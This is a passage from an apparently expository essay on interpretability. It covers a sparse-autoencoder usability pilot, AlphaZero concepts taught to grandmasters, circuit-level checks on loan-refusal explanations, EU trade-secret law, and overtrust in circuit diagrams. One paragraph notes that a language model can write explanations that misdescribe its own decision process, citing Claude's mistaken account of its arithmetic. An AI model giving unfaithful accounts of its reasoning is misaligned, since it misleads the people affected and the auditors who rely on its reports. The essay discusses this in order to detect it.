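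Five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders each explored the model for 30 minutes. They liked the tool and found the ranking helpful, but some features made no sense to them, and others behaved differently when the students tested them on their own text. Short extracts were part of the problem, because words outside an extract can influence a feature's activation within it. For some features with high error rates, the students couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the articles had the wrong labels. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text, which is closer to what someone needs to explain a single decision.

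The study was a pilot of the tool's usability, so it didn't measure whether the students understood the model better afterwards. It would help to add a comparison group that received only the misclassified articles. Plain photographs worked well in the image study, so reading twenty of the errors might be as informative as browsing features.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most encouraging case comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

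AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The researchers took the continuation it rated best in a position and several it rated worse. They then searched for a direction in the network's activations along which the best continuation scored higher at every step, and favoured directions that used few activations. This direction might represent an idea behind the plan, such as making the pieces more active. The researchers also searched for directions along which the best continuation scored lower, since the purpose of a plan can be to avoid something.

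The researchers looked for advanced ideas only in chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which implies an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one.

Most of the directions were not useful, and the researchers removed them with two tests. One measured whether a concept was teachable. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of the network to imitate AlphaZero's moves in positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in other such positions. Networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

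The other test measured novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and tried to rebuild each concept's direction $v$ from the main directions in each set:

$$\text{novelty} = \lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{human}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{AlphaZero}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the closest match that each set allows. A positive value means AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. The researchers required this to hold however many main directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

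Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This test is demanding because the players had to use the idea in positions they hadn't seen. It also suits the scientist in the table, who hopes to learn something from the model that people don't know. But with four players, it is hard to separate the effect of a particular concept from the general benefit of studying AlphaZero's moves. The experiment with networks controlled for this better because it included a comparison with random positions.

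The researchers used the internal analysis to choose example positions and moves, and the grandmasters learned from these without having to read a vector or a circuit diagram. The grandmasters could also practise, and their years of training helped them work out what the examples had in common. A borrower who has been refused a loan, however, has only one case to learn from and doesn't want to become an expert on the bank's model.

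### Explanations that users never see

Mechanistic work could also help the borrower indirectly, by checking the bank's plain explanation. A language model can write a fluent refusal letter that doesn't describe how it reached the decision, much as Claude gave a mistaken account of how it added numbers. If the letter gives heavy debt as the reason, an engineer could suppress the features for debt and see whether the model then approves the loan. The borrower would receive a one-sentence explanation, and the bank or an auditor would keep the evidence for it.

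For many letters, it is enough for the engineer to lower the debt in the application and run the model again. Internal evidence is more useful when no single change to the input isolates the factor being tested. For example, a model might infer the applicant's district from the postcode, the name of a school and the branch where the account was opened, so deleting the postcode would reveal little about whether the district affected the decision. If one feature represents the district whatever the source, ablating it tests all three routes at once. An unchanged decision still wouldn't prove that the model ignored the district, because a more specific feature may represent it instead.

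The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may offer a way to use such evidence. A company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that national law can't exclude access to trade secrets through a blanket rule. An authority could examine technical evidence that would be useless in a letter to the applicant, though it may not have staff who can assess a circuit.

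The opposite danger is that people trust a circuit diagram too much. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Miller's findings suggest that people expect an explanation to name one or two causes, so a tidy path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" may feel complete. People can't tell from the diagram that default pruning can remove nearly a third of the inputs to a graph's influential nodes, or that some labels may be wrong. The risk is especially high for the loan officer, because a convincing diagram could discourage the officer from correcting a bad refusal.

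People may like an explanation tool and still draw wrong conclusions from it, so favourable feedback doesn't show that the tool helps them understand the model. A better experiment could adapt the task from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), in which participants saw two copies of an image, each with a different part covered, and judged which change would affect a unit's activation less. For a loan model, participants could see two changes to a refused application and judge which would do more to reverse the refusal. One group would receive the correct circuit, another the same circuit with its labels shuffled, and a third only the application. The circuit would be useful if the first group predicted better than the third. If the group with shuffled labels felt as confident as the group with correct ones, the diagram would be creating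 trust whether or not it was accurate.
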